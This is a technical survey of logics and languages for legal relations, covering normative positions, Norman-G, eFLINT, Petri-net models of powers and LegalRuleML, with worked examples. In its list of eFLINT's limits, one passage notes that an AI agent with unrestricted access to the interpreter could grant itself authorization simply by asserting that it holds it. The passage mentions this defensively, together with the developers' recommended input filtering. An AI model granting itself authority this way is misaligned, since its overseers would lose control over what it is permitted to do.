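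The number of positions grows very quickly with the number of outcomes. A single outcome either holds or does not, and each party either did or did not bring about whichever is the case, so two parties have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint ways of acting on it. They have 64 on two outcomes and 512 on three. The number of positions rises from 255 for one outcome to about 1.8 × 10^19 for two and 2^512 − 1, or about 1.3 × 10^154, for three, which is too many to print, let alone choose from.

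Sergot concluded from this that there is no point in looking for any fixed set of basic types, however large, that can express every normative relation between two parties, because one can always add detail. Hohfeld had offered the eight relations as such a set, calling them the "lowest common denominators" of legal talk. A small vocabulary is still useful, because every one of those 10^154 positions is a combination of statements built from "may", "sees to it that", "and" and "not".

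### Colouring instead of proving

Analysts can work with a list of this size if they never have to see it. Sergot's program Norman-G, described in the 2001 article, shows a diagram of possible situations, with coarse descriptions at the top and finer ones below. "There is a fence" might stand at the top, and below it "a brought the fence about" and "there is a fence, but not through a". The program colours a box blue if the rules permit that situation and red if they forbid it. A user colours a few boxes by answering questions, and the rest follows:

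- If a box is red, every box below it turns red, since a forbidden situation has no permitted version.
- If a box is blue, every box above it turns blue.
- If all the boxes directly below a box are red, that box turns red too.
- If a box is blue and all but one of the boxes directly below it are red, the remaining one turns blue, because the permission has to come from somewhere.

If a rule requires a fence, "no fence" is red, and so are both of its finer versions, the one where neighbour a is responsible for the absence and the one where a is not. "Fence" is blue, so at least one of the boxes below it must also be blue. That leaves three of the fifteen positions: a must put up the fence, a must leave it to others, or a may do either. If the user then answers that a may not put it up, the program colours the remaining box blue without asking another question.

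This is why Norman-G needs no theorem prover, the kind of software that searches for a proof that one formula follows from others. The logic fixes in advance which boxes exist and which lie below which, so the program only has to follow lines in a diagram and doesn't examine the formulas. The finest boxes are also easy to generate, because a program can mechanically list the combinations in which each party did or did not bring about the actual state of affairs. Sergot notes that a program could instead build the list by testing each combination for consistency, but the diagram makes the tests unnecessary for the usual logics.

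An analyst can stop before settling every point. If nobody knows or cares about a point, its boxes stay uncoloured, and the result is a set of positions instead of a single one. A drafter can then see which points the rules have left open.

Sergot had been working towards such software for some time. In *Formal Specification of Security Requirements using the Theory of Normative Positions*, Jones and Sergot (1992) applied the theory to published examples of access rules for sensitive medical records in a hospital database. The requirements in these examples were incomplete and imprecise, and Jones and Sergot aimed to make them exact enough for a computer system.

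### The car park

The main demonstration concerns a university car park and goes back to a 1988 article by Ronald Lee. He wrote the car park's rules in a language where each rule ends by labelling an action as permitted, obligatory or prohibited. Administrators could park freely, faculty members needed a permit, and students had to park elsewhere. Sergot questioned whether three labels are enough, since a label on "park" does not show what the gatekeeper may do or whether other people may interfere. He proposed rules of the form "if conditions, then normative position", with positions as detailed as the application needs. Lee's language is the special case with the coarsest positions.

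Sergot's version has four parties and three cars. Administrator a may park and owns two of the cars. Administrator b, who has fallen into disgrace, owns the third and is banned from the car park. The other parties are a passer-by, c, and a gatekeeper, g, who has to enforce the rules. The parties can act jointly in 32,768 ways, and the number of normative positions has 9,865 digits.

Sergot starts with the rules anyone would infer from the description, that b's car must not be in the car park and that each of a's cars may be there but need not be. He then sets aside the passer-by and the gatekeeper, and divides the rest into one problem about a's two cars and another about b's car. With two administrators and three cars there are 512 ways of acting, and the ban on b's car alone marks half of them red (forbidden). The ban also settles some questions that the user would otherwise have to answer.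 For example, neither a nor b may see to it that b's car is parked, because those boxes lie below one that is already red.

The remaining questions start simply and soon become harder:

- May both of a's cars be in the car park at the same time? The original rule allowed administrators to park, and each car taken separately may be there. Neither fact gives the answer, and Sergot would check with the car park authorities.
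- May car a1 be there if a did not bring that about? If the answer is no, the rules forbid a friend of a's to leave the car there without a's involvement.
- May car a1 be absent if a did not bring that about? A "no" here would mean that a breaks the rules whenever the car is missing for some other reason.
- May b, who is banned, bring it about that a's car is parked?
- May a see to it that b's car is *not* there? Sergot finds this far from clear. Talking b out of driving to work and having the car towed away would both count as seeing to it, and few car parks would treat them alike.

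Sergot published detailed transcripts of the dialogue in 2001. In the later survey, he estimates that it takes about a dozen questions for the two smaller problems and about another dozen to reach a single position for both administrators and all three cars. The number depends on the answers, because a "no" to a broad question colours many boxes at once.

Sergot imagines the car park as a computer file and the parked cars as entries in it. The gatekeeper becomes a program that decides who may insert or delete data, and the question about two cars becomes one about two entries. A database administrator who has permitted each entry has not yet decided whether both may be in the file together.

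### Normative independence

Two matters are normatively independent when every permitted way of acting on one may be combined with every permitted way of acting on the other. Whether a's car is parked on Monday and whether a borrows a library book are presumably independent. Whether a parks the first of two cars and whether a parks the second are not independent if a is entitled to only one space.

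Even if A is permitted and B is permitted, it does not logically follow that "A and B" is permitted, which is why the full list is so long. But an analyst who knows that two matters are unrelated can declare them independent. A combined situation is then blue whenever both of its parts are blue. If either part is red, the ordinary colouring rules already make it red.

With two parties and three independent outcomes, the analyst makes three separate choices among 255 positions, which gives about 16.6 million possibilities instead of 10^154. More importantly, the analyst has at most 24 boxes to colour, eight for each outcome, instead of 512. Real cases become tractable because most things that people do at the same time don't interact, so an analyst can concentrate on the few that do.

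A wrong declaration is dangerous for the same reason. Suppose a firm lets a consultant read the files of either of two competing clients but not both. If the analyst declares the two files independent, the resulting position permits the consultant to read both, even if the analyst answers every question in the dialogue correctly. The program cannot detect the mistake because it relies on the analyst to say whether the rules treat the files independently.

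### What the positions leave out

E_b F means that b brings about F, without specifying how or whether b meant to. Two parties can also bring about the same outcome at once. In the car park, a banned person b *may* therefore bring it about that a's car is parked, provided there is one permitted situation in which a parks and b also contributes to the car's being there, perhaps by accident. Reading "b sees to it that a's car is parked" as "b parks a's car" leads to the wrong conclusion that b may not. Sergot points out that Lindahl makes this mistake when he writes that a man called John may neither bring about nor prevent the painting of his neighbour's house, since it is no business of John's. The two might together bring it about that the house is white without breaking any rule.

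This weakens the promise that an analyst will miss nothing. The list is complete, but each question on it uses E, which ordinary readers are likely to misunderstand, and the program takes their answers as given. Sergot's theory deliberately assumes very little about E so that it fits many logics of action. Anyone who applies the theory to a real system has to choose one of these logics and explain it to the people answering the questions.

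The number of positions grows further when acts are nested. The gatekeeper's job concerns what b does, so describing it requires one E inside another: g may see to it that b does not see to it that b's car is parked. Even for two parties and one outcome, a modest selection of such nested statements gives 16 ways of acting and 65,535 positions. In one family of logics, nobody can see to it that another party sees to something, which reduces the figures to 12 and 4,095. Sergot works out four subtly different ways in which the gatekeeper might keep b's car out, but doubts that distinguishing them has any value, since the theory may be "offering a level of precision that is simply unusable in practice".

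The theory also does not represent time. A gatekeeper might be allowed to turn a banned car away at the entrance but not to remove one already inside. Both acts result in "b's car is not parked", so the basic language cannot distinguish them. Sergot sketches a remedy that treats each act as a transition with a state before and a state after. Keeping the car out starts and ends with the car not parked, while removing it starts with the car parked. The gatekeeper's permission can then cover the first transition but not the second.

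Conditions raise a related difficulty about timing. Suppose Alice may park if and only if it is raining. Parking takes time, so someone has to decide whether it must be raining when she starts, when she finishes, or throughout. A similar question arises when a program's permission to download a file depends on a subscription that expires partway through the download.

The normative positions do not include legal power. Kanger's terminology obscures this, because one of his simple types is called "power" but means only a permission to see to something. Sergot and Andrew Jones gave a separate account of legal power, in which certain acts by certain people count as changes in legal relations.

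The gap shows up in ordinary rights. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* describes two rules in Hungary that people call a right to know about politicians' assets. Members of parliament must submit declarations for publication, whereas local representatives must do so once a citizen asks. Citizens have a claim from the start under the first rule, but under the second they have a power, and the duty arises only when somebody uses it. A position that lists who must publish what can describe the situation before or after the request, but not how the request creates the duty.

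Finally, the positions do not record to whom a duty is owed. Lindahl's proposal, under which a duty is owed to whoever would be wronged by a failure to fulfil it, could fill this gap. From this proposal and a few further assumptions, Sergot derives the attractive result that if x owes y a duty to see to something, then y owes x a duty not to see to the opposite. For example, a lender who is entitled to have a bicycle back on Friday may not lock the borrower's garage to prevent its return. But recording to whom each duty is owed multiplies the number of positions again.

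### Extensions and later uses

*Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* uses Lindahl's seven one-party types as operators in norms for software agents. Each operator turns a description, such as "x moves into this square", into a statement about what x may or must do. A norm can therefore have any of seven kinds of consequence, where a simpler language offers only permission or prohibition.

Andrew Jones and Xavier Parent applied the method to speech in 2008 to study rights such as the right to silence. A speaker can tell a listener that A is true, say that A is false, say both and so give conflicting information, or stay silent. These four ways of informing yield fifteen positions. The positions do not separate truth from lies, since asserting A is honest only if A is true. Also specifying whether A is true gives eight combinations and 255 positions.

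Other authors keep the symbols and drop the enumeration. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* sets out to state what different scholars have meant by a right to privacy. Its logic gives every duty two names, one for the party who owes it and one for the party to whom it is owed, and adds K for "knows" and ◇ for "it is possible that". One version of privacy as control over information φ includes this duty, which a company c owes to a user a:

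O_{c→a} E_c ◇E_a ¬◇K_b φ

In words, the company must see to it that the user can see to it that b has no way of knowing φ. The paper adds that users owe nobody a duty to reveal the information, and that others cannot impose one. It also covers people who cannot keep others out, such as a patient who depends on a carer. The carer inevitably learns private things, so the patient's privacy consists in the power to forbid the carer to pass them on. On one reading, it also includes the power to forbid the carer to let the patient know that the carer has noticed.

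The formulas make these theories easier to compare, but an author who chooses them by hand can miss cases. The formula meant to protect a's freedom rules out b imposing a duty on a, owed to b, to give b access, but it does not rule out an employer ordering a to give b access. Systematically listing who might impose the duty, to whom a would owe it and who would get the information would have revealed that case. The paper is presented as a first step, proves no general results about its logic, and leaves exceptions to these rights for later.

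Rong and Ding add time to their logic, so it can express that a borrower must pay interest every year until the loan is repaid. An algorithm can decide whether any given formula is logically valid. They approximate a power as the availability of some act now after which a legal relation holds at the next moment. They acknowledge that this ties legal power to physical ability, which Hohfeld insisted on keeping separate. They also suggest a looser formula, under which a person has a power if a certain act by that person would always be followed by the legal change, whether or not the person can perform it.

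Rong and Ding's logic also gives each party a separate "ought". That makes duties easier to assign, but it gives up Lindahl's joint positions, such as the obligation that one neighbour or the other put up the fence. They think the law should not need such obligations, since it assigns duties to individuals, often regardless of what others do. Lindahl's list is longer, at 127 positions, because he thought such distinctions worth making.

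For a program that has to act on the rules, the order of events matters more than the number of possible positions. Marino and colleagues therefore use only two kinds of position, a duty or a power that a named party has concerning a step in a process. Each completed step switches positions on or off.

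## Languages that carry out changes in legal relations: eFLINT and process models

A list of permissions becomes outdated when an event changes those permissions. Suppose a program stores the entry "the broker may sell the guitar" on Monday. By Friday the owner may have withdrawn the guitar from sale, a creditor may have forced the broker into insolvency, or a customer may have bought the guitar. Somebody could correct the entry by hand after each event, or the program could store the rules that connect events to legal relations and recalculate the list after each reported event. The second approach requires a language that can state which events have legal effects and what those effects are.

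### Acts that count as other acts

The philosopher John Searle described rules that create legal or social facts with the formula "X counts as Y in context C", which Ruiter (1997) takes as a starting point for analysing legal institutions. Raising an arm counts as a bid at an auction and as a request to speak in a classroom. In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned the idea into logic. They wrote

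E_i A ⇒_s E_i B

for "in institution s, party i's seeing to it that A counts as i's seeing to it that B". When this holds, i has the institutional power to bring about B by doing A. For an auctioneer d, A might be that the hammer falls and B that the painting is sold. Once the hammer has fallen, logicians write D_s E_d B, meaning that it is official in s that d has sold the painting. Nothing about the painting itself has changed.

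The formula applies only to the party it names. If a bidder bangs the hammer on the desk, no sale follows, because no such rule holds for bidders. The formula also contains neither O nor P, so it doesn't specify whether the auctioneer was permitted to sell. The arrow, like Allen's IF, had to differ from the "if" of textbook logic.

### The parts of an eFLINT specification

In *eFLINT* (2020), van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues describe a set of norms as a system that moves between states. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Acts and events create some facts and end others, and all the rest carry over to the next state. An author builds a specification from these parts:

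- A fact is a statement about named things, such as "Ann has lent Ben the bicycle". The author can enter facts directly or write rules that derive them from other facts.
- An act has an actor, preconditions, and effects that create or end facts.
- A duty has a holder, who must perform it, a claimant, to whom the holder owes it, and conditions under which it is violated.
- An event changes facts without anybody acting, as when a deadline passes.
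- A physical action is something that people or programs do in the world. The author can tie it to a legal act with the words "Syncs with", so that doing the one performs the other.
- An open type is a kind of fact whose truth comes from outside the specification.

In eFLINT, acts and duties are facts, so an act can create a duty for somebody else or make another act available. The language represents legal power this way and has no separate keyword for it.

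The specification below covers a version of the bicycle loan in which Ben keeps the bicycle until Ann asks for it. Empty brackets mean "for the parties already named".

```
Fact lender
Fact borrower
Fact lent Identified by lender * borrower
Fact overdue Identified by borrower

Duty must-return Holder borrower Claimant lender
  Violated when overdue()

Act ask-back Actor lender Related to borrower
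  Holds when lent()
  Creates must-return()

Act give-back Actor borrower Related to lender
  Holds when lent()
  Terminates lent(), must-return()

Event deadline-passes Related to borrower
  Creates overdue()
```

Under the current rules of the language, a run goes like this:

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `+lender(Ann). +borrower(Ben). +lent(Ann, Ben).` | The loan exists. Ann can ask for the bicycle and Ben can give it back. |
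| 2 | `ask-back(Ann, Ben).` | Ben has a duty to Ann to return the bicycle. No violation. |
| 3 | `deadline-passes(Ben).` | Ben is overdue, and the interpreter reports a violated duty. |
| 4 | `give-back(Ben, Ann).` | The loan and the duty end. |
| 5 | `ask-back(Ann, Ben).` | The loan is over, so the act lacks its precondition. The interpreter reports a violating act, creates the duty anyway, and reports that duty as violated too. |

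When a duty is violated, the interpreter in the 2020 article prints "violated duty!" followed by the duty's name, holder and claimant. The second report in step 5 shows that the specification mistakenly never ends the fact that Ben is overdue. Specification writers find such errors by running cases.

The first report in step 5 is more troublesome. Ben now owes Ann a bicycle that he has already returned, because she performed an act she was not entitled to perform. In early versions the interpreter carried out such an act only if the user forced it. Van Binsbergen and colleagues changed this in version 3, so that an act could be forbidden and still have its effects. The default suits the dealer who sells a guitar left for "display only", but not the neighbour who signs a contract to sell Ann's car. In cases like the neighbour's, the author has to attach the condition to the effect as well,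 which for the loan means writing:

```
Creates must-return() When lent()
```

With this line, an unfounded request still counts as a violation but creates no duty. So for every precondition the author must decide whether it limits permission, power or both. If the author overlooks this choice, the language's default applies. Allen and Saxon found that "shall not vote" leaves the same choice open.

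### What counts as a violation

Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios*, define both kinds of report exactly. An act or duty is enabled in a state when it holds there and no precondition rules it out. Then:

- violating act ↔ performed ∧ ¬enabled
- violated duty ↔ enabled ∧ a violation condition is true

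Steps 1 to 3 of the run contain a violated duty and no violating act. A history can also contain the reverse.

The rule for acts does not distinguish forbidden acts from merely unrequested ones. In the 2020 article's example, a child can ask a parent for help with homework, which gives the parent a duty to help, and the act of helping holds only while that duty exists. Under this rule, a parent who helps without being asked commits a violation. An author can avoid this with a looser precondition, as in the loan, where Ben may return the bicycle before Ann asks. But the only ways to leave an act unregulated in eFLINT are to make it a physical action or to write a rule that always allows it.

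Esterhuyse and colleagues needed an exact definition because the original interpreter gave wrong results on rules containing "not". In their example, anyone who accesses a hospital's X-ray dataset must notify its controller within ten time steps, and the administrator is the controller if nobody else is. Amy takes control of the X-rays, and then Bob accesses them. Bob should have a duty to notify only Amy, but the interpreter also gave him a duty to notify the administrator. It had derived that the administrator was the controller before it took Amy's control into account, and it never retracted that result. Renaming the type "user" to "agent" changed the interpreter's output.

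The proposed remedy is to translate eFLINT into Clingo, an established solver for logic programs. Under the new semantics, the administrator controls the X-rays exactly when nobody else does. Contradictory rules, such as "a bidder is ready if that bidder is not ready", have no solution, and rules that leave a tie have several, so whoever wrote the rules learns that something is wrong. Clingo can also search the translated rules, for example for a sequence of permitted acts that still ends in a violated duty.

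### Getting facts into the interpreter

The interpreter uses only the information it is given. eFLINT has no clock, so in step 3 some person or program has to report that the deadline has passed. The 2020 article suggests that the claimant of a duty start a timer and report when it runs out, so the claimant has to judge what a phrase like "without undue delay" means.

An eFLINT rule can tie a physical action to a legal act, so that performing the action also performs the act. In an auction example, van Binsbergen and colleagues tie raising a hand to placing a bid, with the price calculated from the number of earlier bids. Bidding for a watch starts at 100, and each further bid adds 20. After Alice, Bob, Alice, Chloe and Bob have raised their hands, the auctioneer ends the bidding and Bob owes 180. (The accompanying text gives 140 because it assumes steps of 10.) The rule classifies each raised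 hand as a bid, which a court might otherwise have to do. Preconditions on a physical action limit what a person is able to do, while preconditions on a legal act limit what they are permitted to do.

Open types deal with missing information. If the interpreter has no information about whether Ann lent the bicycle, it normally assumes that she did not. If the author declares loans an open type, the interpreter stops and requests the missing fact. However, the check for violated duties appears to skip any duty whose violation condition depends on an unknown fact, based on the version 3.1 source code on Hackage, the Haskell package archive. If so, a report that lists no violations would not mean that everyone has complied.

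A program can check whether an act is enabled and block it if not, or let the act happen and respond to any violation. *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025) describes a tool that takes the second approach with applications for relief from municipal taxes. It shows users the available actions, open duties and violations, but does not prevent violations.

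### Frames for lawyers

eFLINT is short for "executable FLINT". FLINT is a notation in which a legal expert fills in a form, called a frame, for each act, fact and duty in a text. Lawyers are supposed to fill in these frames rather than write eFLINT code. Breteler's *The FLINT Ontology* lists questions that frames should answer. For an act, they include who can perform it, who can be its recipient, when it is valid, and what duties the actor has afterwards. For a duty, they include which acts create it and what the holder must do to end it.

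One simplified frame from canon law describes assisting at a marriage. The actor is a priest or an official known as an ordinary, and the spouses have their own slot. The act ends a "marriage attempt" and creates a "valid marriage". A program can translate this frame into executable eFLINT code. That code represents "valid marriage" only as true or false, so it can't record who is married. A programmer has to add the couple, and must know whether the software will handle one case at a time or many.

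### Eleven systems and two implementations

In their 2025 review, since updated, van Binsbergen and colleagues list eleven software systems that use eFLINT. They include an editor for FLINT frames, a tool that generates access policies for medical data, a planner for distributed data processing and several programs that monitor other programs. Most are laboratory prototypes or demonstrations with stakeholders. One, a Dutch platform for exchanging datasets that opened in October 2025, is in service. It checks transactions against its own rules and part of European data protection law, mainly to confirm that the parties have agreed on a lawful purpose. The list is weaker evidence that eFLINT works in practice than its length suggests, because the language's developers took part in much of the work and report the results.

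The platform runs on the Clingo-based interpreter. The review compares this version with the reference interpreter, which was written to be easy to read and change, on the platform's 1,543 lines of rules:

| Test case | Clingo-based interpreter | Reference interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.47 s | 15.5 s |
| Intermediate | 1.15 s | 15.4 s |
| Most complex (49 statements) | 3.71 s | 19.5 s |

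The advantage shrinks from about 33 times to about 5 times as the cases grow. On small artificial tests, the Clingo version was usually at least twice as fast, and up to 25 times as fast on long chains of derivations, though it was slower on one that listed prime numbers. The Clingo version's times include writing out thousands of lines of results. A few seconds is acceptable for approving a data transaction but would be slow for a program that needs approval before opening each file.

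The faster interpreter also lacks features that would be useful to a running program. It does not support open types and does not yet distinguish physical actions from legal acts. It takes the whole specification and history at once, so a program must resubmit everything to add a new event. The reference interpreter has none of these limitations, and van Binsbergen (2026), in *eflint*, published a new release of it in August 2026. However, the review calls the reference interpreter impractical for programs to query beyond basic examples.

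The review is frank about other limits:

- Neither interpreter can report which rules and events made a fact true, and the developers consider this essential for explaining a decision.
- Legal experts without programming experience find the language hard to use.
- There is no way to rank norms that conflict. The 2020 article had already met this problem in a project with two banks, where fulfilling a duty under one policy could violate another.
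- Nothing in the language hides internal facts from outside users. Anyone who can send statements to an unrestricted interpreter can enter a fact such as `+lent(Cy, Ben)`, and so give Cy the power to demand Ann's bicycle.
- If a change in the law alters the structure of the facts, somebody has to convert the stored records, and the developers have not shown how.

The fourth limit is serious if the user is an AI agent, because the agent could grant itself an authorization by stating that it has one. The developers recommend wrapping the interpreter in software that accepts only certain inputs.

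### Symboleo and DPCL

Symboleo is a language for contracts that also starts from Hohfeld's powers and duties. It has built-in contract states, which an eFLINT author would have to define. Its narrower scope has made tools easier to build, and other researchers have translated Symboleo contracts into smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. eFLINT is a better fit for a general law such as the data protection regulation, which has no signing parties and isn't concluded the way a contract is.

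DPCL, which Sileno, van Binsbergen and others proposed in 2022, also treats power as a separate concept alongside obligation and permission. They call it a "language template", so it is closer to a design for such languages than an alternative to eFLINT's interpreters.

According to Marino and colleagues, Symboleo represents powers and their effects but does not separately model what the parties are able to do. They see a related weakness in eFLINT, which can link physical and legal events but leaves the relation between powers and duties implicit. Their own model, published in October 2026, represents ability separately from legal relations. They want the two compared, and cite the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as one reason.

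### The consignment as a process

Marino and colleagues describe ability with a Petri net, a diagram of a process in which places hold tokens. Each step takes tokens from some places and puts tokens in others, and can happen only if the tokens it needs are there. This suits goods that a broker can sell only once, because the sale uses up the "goods" token and no other step that needs it can then happen.

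An owner O has left goods with a broker B, who has a creditor C. B can sell only if O has given the instruction, O's mandate is active and the goods are still there. Alongside the net, the model keeps a set I of active positions. A position is either pow(a, t), the power of party a to carry out step t, or duty(a, t), a's duty to do so. Each step switches positions on and off:

| Step | Switches on | Switches off |
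|---|---|---|
| Start | pow(O, instruct), pow(O, terminate), pow(B, sell), pow(C, bankrupt) | |
| O instructs B to sell | duty(B, sell) | pow(O, instruct) |
| B sells | | duty(B, sell) |
| O terminates the mandate | | pow(B, sell), pow(O, terminate) |
| C has B declared bankrupt | pow(C, seize) | pow(B, sell), pow(C, bankrupt) |
| C seizes the goods | | pow(C, seize) |

The model simplifies the law by assuming that C can seize goods that belong to O. Two conditions then test whether the positions match what the parties can do. M stands for the current arrangement of tokens, and can_M(a, t) means that party a can carry out step t now. A step is realisable if it can happen now or after some sequence of further steps. Where each position concerns a single step, as here, the definitions are:

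- **Grounded:** if pow(a, t) or duty(a, t) is in I, then t is a step that a can perform and t is realisable from M.
- **Legitimate:** if can_M(a, t), then pow(a, t) is in I.

A grounded state has no power that its holder can never use and no duty that its holder can never fulfil. A legitimate state has no ability without a matching power. In the general version, a position can cover several alternative steps, and only one of them needs to be usable.

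Running the consignment through different orders of events gives:

| Steps so far | Can B sell? | pow(B, sell) | duty(B, sell) | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Instruct, sell | No | Yes | No | A power that has outlived the goods |
| Instruct, bankrupt | Yes | No | Yes | An ability without power |
| Instruct, bankrupt, seize | No | No | Yes | A duty that B can no longer fulfil |
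| Instruct, terminate | No | No | Yes | The same |

In the third row, the insolvent broker B can still sell because the bankruptcy leaves both the goods and the mandate token in place. B also still has a duty to sell, but no legal power to do it. Neither condition tests directly for a duty without a power, and the problem shows up in the model only because B happens to be able to sell. The last row follows from the same table, since O's termination uses up the mandate but no rule cancels B's duty.

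These faults can arise even if nobody misbehaves, because they come from the order in which three independent parties act. A designer can therefore find them in advance by checking every reachable state. There are finitely many such states as long as the number of tokens is limited.

### Repairs, and an unanswered question

Marino and colleagues prove that rules alone cannot remove an ability, because their rules only switch positions on and off and never block a step. A power or duty that nobody can use needs a new rule to end it. An ability without power needs a change to the process, such as taking away the broker's access to the goods. Another option is to give the broker the missing power, but they reject this without an independent reason, because it would legalize a design fault.

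In their repaired consignment, selling, termination and bankruptcy each use up the mandate token, so only one of them can happen. Each also cancels B's duty and all the initial powers. The repair must still allow the useful outcomes, because a process in which nothing can happen also passes both tests. They made this repair by hand and leave automatic repair to future work.

The tests are weaker than their names suggest. "Realisable" means only that a step could happen, so a broker with goods but no interested customers has a grounded duty to sell, although the broker cannot control whether a sale happens. The model also has no privileges, so legitimacy requires a power for every step anyone can take, even harmless ones such as dusting the goods. The term duty(B, sell) does not record that B owes the duty to O, whom eFLINT would store as the claimant.

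The model does not determine whether an act done without power takes effect. If the bankrupt broker sells, the process moves on, the goods are gone and the rule for selling cancels the broker's duty, as after a proper sale. The model classes the sale as illegitimate but does not determine who then owns the goods. Jones and Sergot's formula gives an answer once somebody has stated which acts count as a sale by an insolvent broker. An eFLINT author would have to write the same legal judgement into the effects of the act.

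## LegalRuleML: exceptions, sources and competing interpretations

A rule about other people's assets may depend on several texts. LegalRuleML is a format for recording which rule is an exception to which, which country's rule applies and whose reading of a disputed term to follow. A program needs all three to apply European data protection law, which lets a child of 16 consent to an online service's use of personal data, lets each member state lower that age to as little as 13, and leaves courts to decide what a "data breach" is.

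LegalRuleML uses XML, a text format that marks each piece of information with labelled tags, and extends RuleML, a general format for exchanging rules between programs. *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (OASIS, 2021) became a standard on 30 August 2021 after a vote. Ensign (2021) reports nine consents and no objections. OASIS lists no later version.

### What a file contains

Each rule has an "if" part and a "then" part. A constitutive statement is a "counts as" rule of the kind Searle described, such as a rule about transfers of ownership. A prescriptive statement attaches an obligation, permission, prohibition or right to some conduct.

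LegalRuleML's deontic elements can name a bearer, whom the norm mainly addresses, and an auxiliary party. Ben's duty to return Ann's bicycle is an Obligation with Ben as bearer and Ann as auxiliary party. This also covers Ann's right in Hohfeld's sense. The Right element has a different meaning. It gives its bearer a permission and implies obligations or prohibitions on other parties so that the bearer can use it. Hohfeld's man with the shrimp salad would have had such a Right if the owners had also promised to keep out of his way. Rule writers can leave the parties out, as OASIS does in the licensing example below.

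Further elements describe the rules themselves:

| Question | What the author can record |
|---|---|
| Where does the rule come from? | A link to the legal text, which can be as fine as a single word. One provision can support several rules, and one rule can rest on several provisions. |
| Who encoded it? | A person, a database or a bot, and the role in which they did so |
| Who stands behind the norm? | An authority, such as a parliament |
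| Where does it apply? | A territory, such as Scotland, or a subject matter |
| When? | The dates on which it comes into force, takes effect and applies |

The dates let a program choose between versions of a law. In OASIS's example from American copyright law, minimum statutory damages for an ordinary infringement rise from $250 to $500 and then to $750, and the program selects the amount valid at the time of the infringement. The dates concern only the rule's validity, so a deadline inside the rule, such as Ben's Friday, has to go into its conditions.

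### One exception, worked through

OASIS takes its main example of an exception from an Australian law of 2009, which forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence. In simplified markup:

```
<LegalSource key="section29"/>

<Association>
  <appliesSource keyref="#section29"/>
  <toTarget keyref="#ban"/>
  <toTarget keyref="#licensed"/>
</Association>

<Override over="#licensed" under="#ban"/>

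<PrescriptiveStatement key="ban">
  <if>   person(X) </if>
  <then> <Prohibition> engageInCredit(X) </Prohibition> </then>
</PrescriptiveStatement>

<PrescriptiveStatement key="licensed">
  <if>   holdsLicence(X) </if>
  <then> <Permission> engageInCredit(X) </Permission> </then>
</PrescriptiveStatement>
```

Both rules apply to a person who holds a licence, and they contradict each other. In textbook logic anything at all follows from a contradiction, so a program could then "prove" that the licence holder owes money to a stranger. Defeasible reasoning avoids this. An engine that reasons defeasibly reaches a conclusion in three steps:

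1. It finds a rule that supports the conclusion and whose conditions hold.
2. It looks for rules with the opposite conclusion whose conditions also hold.
3. It accepts the conclusion only if a supporting rule overrides each of those opponents.

If neither side wins, the engine draws no conclusion. Suppose an author adds a rule, "court-ban", under which nobody whom a court has banned may engage in credit:

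| Facts | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | ban | Forbidden |
| Licence | ban, licensed | Permitted, because "licensed" overrides "ban" |
| Licence and court ban | ban, licensed, court-ban | No conclusion |
| The same, after the author adds an Override of "court-ban" over "licensed" | ban, licensed, court-ban | Forbidden |

OASIS recognizes both strong permission, which needs an explicit rule, and weak permission, which is the absence of a provable prohibition. Because the Override is missing, the engine cannot prove that the banned person is prohibited from engaging in credit, so a program that accepts weak permissions would let that person continue.

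OASIS chose to have rule authors state priorities between pairs of rules. The simpler method of always preferring the more specific rule would wrongly let a detailed council regulation prevail over a general article of the constitution. Governatori, a co-chair of the committee, has shown that another method, giving every rule a numerical weight, cannot reproduce every set of priorities.

Rules also differ in strength. If the conditions of a strict rule are beyond dispute, so is its conclusion. A stronger conflicting rule overrides the conclusion of a defeasible rule. A defeater can only block a conclusion. For example, a pending application to renew a licence might block the conclusion that lending is forbidden without establishing that lending is permitted.

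### When somebody breaks a rule

A list of duties can set out what someone must do after violating one of them. For example, Ben must return the bicycle by Friday. If he doesn't, he must pay a late fee, and if he doesn't pay the fee, he must give up his deposit. Each duty takes effect only once Ben has violated all those before it. Putting anything after a permission in the list would serve no purpose, because nobody can violate a permission.

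An author can also write a penalty as a separate statement and link it to every rule whose breach it punishes, as statutes often do. LegalRuleML calls this link a reparation.

Authors can easily misuse the chain, as OASIS does in its credit example. The Australian law in that example sets a criminal penalty of a fine of 200 penalty units, two years in prison, or both. OASIS encodes these as a list in that order. Under its own definition of such lists, imprisonment applies only if the offender fails to pay the fine, whereas the law lets the court choose.

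### Rival readings of one text

Like Allen and Saxon's MINT, LegalRuleML can represent several readings of an ambiguous text, but it doesn't help find them. An author lists the readings in an element called Alternatives, which marks them as mutually exclusive. Another element, Context, selects at most one for a given purpose.

OASIS illustrates this with an Italian case about a benefit for a freelancer. The statute set the benefit at 80 per cent of five-twelfths, or one third, of the income "earned and reported for tax purposes" in the second year before the application. But Italians reported income the year after they earned it, so a single year's income could not be both earned and reported in that year. For an application made in 1998, there were three readings:

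| Reading | Income that counts | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Earned and reported in 1996 | None, because no such income exists |
| Freelancer's | Earned in 1996 | 12 million lire |
| Employer's | Reported in 1996, so earned in 1995 | 8 million lire |

For illustration, the amounts are calculated as if the freelancer had earned 24 million lire in 1995 and 36 million in 1996. The judge accepted the freelancer's reading. The file keeps all three readings, and a Context selects the accepted one and links it to details of the decision.

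Encoding competing interpretations would be useful to an AI agent that acts under unsettled law, since a program could run every reading and report whether they lead to different answers. Somebody must still choose a reading before the agent acts.

### Whether power and immunity can be stated

LegalRuleML has no element for power, liability, disability or immunity. OASIS does define an authority as a person or organization with the power to create, endorse or enforce norms, but that definition describes who makes or backs a rule, not what Ann can do with her bicycle.

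An author can state the effects of a power indirectly, with a constitutive rule such as "if the dealer delivers the guitar to an ordinary customer, the customer owns it". The author can add a separate prohibition to record that the dealer owed the original owner a duty not to sell, and so describe a sale that is both wrongful and effective. A power to create a duty needs a prescriptive rule, such as "if Ann asks for the bicycle, Ben must return it", because the conclusion of a constitutive rule cannot be an obligation.

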